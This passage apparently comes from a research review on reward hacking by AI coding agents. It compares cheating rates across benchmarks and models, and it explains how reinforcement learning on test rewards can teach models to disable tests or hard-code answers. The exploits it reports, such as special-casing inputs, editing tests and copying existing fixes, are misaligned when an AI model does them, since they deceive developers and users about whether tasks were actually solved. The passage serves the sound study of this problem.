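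These attempts show what the models were inclined to do, but they don't count towards the share of patches that overfit, because a copied fix, like a memorised one, is normally correct.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar behaviour in nine current agents. In the software category, agents could look for the existing fix in the project's history. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did, whereas Kimi K3 did so on 53% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%. However, GPT-6 Sol's average cheating rate across all ten categories, which included mathematics and games, was 72%. The overall rates ranged from 11% for Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

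Phan and colleagues also compared newer and older models on matched examples from four tasks. The older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer opportunities to cheat than newer OpenAI and Google models, and took a smaller share of those they found. More capable agents explore their surroundings more thoroughly, which gives them more chances to cheat, but that can't explain why the newer models also took a larger share of those chances.

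### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Can an honest solution pass? | What the researchers counted | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | no | passes on contradictory tests | generally more, but less among newer Claude models |
| Ozer and Nti | no | special-casing or edited tests | rates from 0% to 100%, with large differences between developers |
| *SpecBench* | yes | gap between visible and held-out tests | a smaller gap |
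| *EvilGenie* | usually | exploits confirmed by a person | no overall trend over time, but less among newer Claude reasoning models |
| *Coding or Cheating?* | yes, but the models could not edit code | attempts to find an existing answer | no ranking by capability |

A more capable model is more likely to find an honest solution when one exists, so it has less need to exploit the tests. On an impossible task, exploiting the tests is the only way to pass, and greater skill can help the model do it. Better programming ability could therefore lower the exploitation rate on solvable tasks and raise it on impossible ones, even if the model's willingness to break rules stays the same.

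Impossible tasks are useful because they separate a model's willingness to exploit tests from the temptation created by a task that is merely difficult. However, Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a wrong test may be desirable even if the instructions forbid it, and Phan and colleagues make a similar criticism. A programmer who found a contradictory test at work might well fix it and tell a colleague. It is fair to count such a fix as a violation when the instructions explicitly forbid it, but it is a much less serious failure than secretly special-casing the input.

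The differences between developers are harder to attribute to skill. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both strong at programming, but in Ozer and Nti's experiment Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 86% of runs. Training is a more likely cause, though the developers' training methods are mostly private. A developer's record in one experiment also does not predict its record in another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested models on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of cheating, at 76.1%, while Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%.

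### Does exploitation move to harder tasks?

Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may exploit tests less often on a fixed benchmark as they improve, because they can solve more of its tasks correctly. Exploitation may then shift to harder tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model exploits tests only on tasks it can't solve honestly. Its exploitation rate is then

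u × e,

where u is the share of tasks it can't solve and e is the share of those tasks on which it exploits the tests. An invented weaker model that can't solve 60% of the tasks and exploits the tests on 10% of those has a rate of 6%. If a stronger model fails to solve only 10% but exploits the tests on 30% of those, its rate is 3%. The rate has halved even though the stronger model is three times as likely to cheat when it is stuck.

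In *EvilGenie*, this adjustment nearly eliminates the difference between Claude Code and Codex. On the clear problems, Claude Code had three exploits and Codex had one, but Claude Code also had far more problems without a legitimate, correct solution (84 compared with 33). Exploits made up 3.6% of these problems for Claude Code and 3.0% for Codex. With so few exploits, neither the original difference nor the adjusted rates give firm evidence about the two models.

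Several experiments support the first part of the idea, that a given model cheats more on harder tasks. Gui's results suggest this for programming. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested it directly by making games harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in a word puzzle. Most of their five models cheated more with each increase in difficulty. On science questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that models guessed or used similar shortcuts on 2.2% of easy questions, 28.3% of competition questions and 37.4% of the hardest ones. However, stronger models relied on shortcuts less. On a hard set, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's.

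*ImpossibleBench* found the opposite, with more exploitation on easier tasks, but this is weak evidence against the idea. None of its tasks had an honest solution, so an easier task made the rest of the work easier to finish without reducing the need to cheat.

Impossible tasks provide a better objection. In *ImpossibleBench*, the newer Claude models exploited tests less often than Sonnet 3.7, even though greater skill could not have helped them pass honestly. At least part of that decline must have another cause, such as training that discourages exploiting tests.

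None of these experiments tested successive models on solvable tasks chosen to be equally hard for each model, so it is still unknown whether each new generation cheats as much at the limit of its ability as the previous one did.

### How training on test results can create the habit

Gui suspects that models learned to look for existing answers during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded as a model attempts many tasks. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a successful exploit receives the same reward as a correct patch. Gui had no access to the models' training, but Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions in *Countdown-Code*.

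The researchers used a number game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, 3 × 5 + 7 is a correct answer. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the problem, but also by changing the problem or the test. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly when a pass was false.

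When the researchers trained eight small open models on this task with rewards for passing the test, only two learned to cheat. They then tried a common preliminary step, fine-tuning the models on solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

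After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but that small fraction was enough for reinforcement learning to raise the cheating rate above 96% in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their honest performance fell as cheating increased. Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Because a genuine attempt can also fail the hidden tests, they used a language model to judge whether each solution had copied test values or returned a fixed answer. Its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share counted as cheating rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards.

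Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to disable the test in the number game, but on HumanEval the trained models hard-coded answers instead. They seem to have learned to seek the reward by any available means.

These were small models in a simple game, so the percentages don't apply to commercial coding agents. An experiment by Thaman, cited by Zhao and colleagues, gives some support for the direction of the effect. In that experiment, reinforcement learning raised the exploitation rate of agents that use software tools from 0.6% to 13.9%. If developers use more reinforcement learning in each generation, capability and exploitation could rise together without one causing the other.

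In *Countdown-Code*, when Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero during reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. Penalising cheating during training also worked fairly well. Strict instructions against cheating suppressed it too, but in one version the model stopped solving problems altogether.
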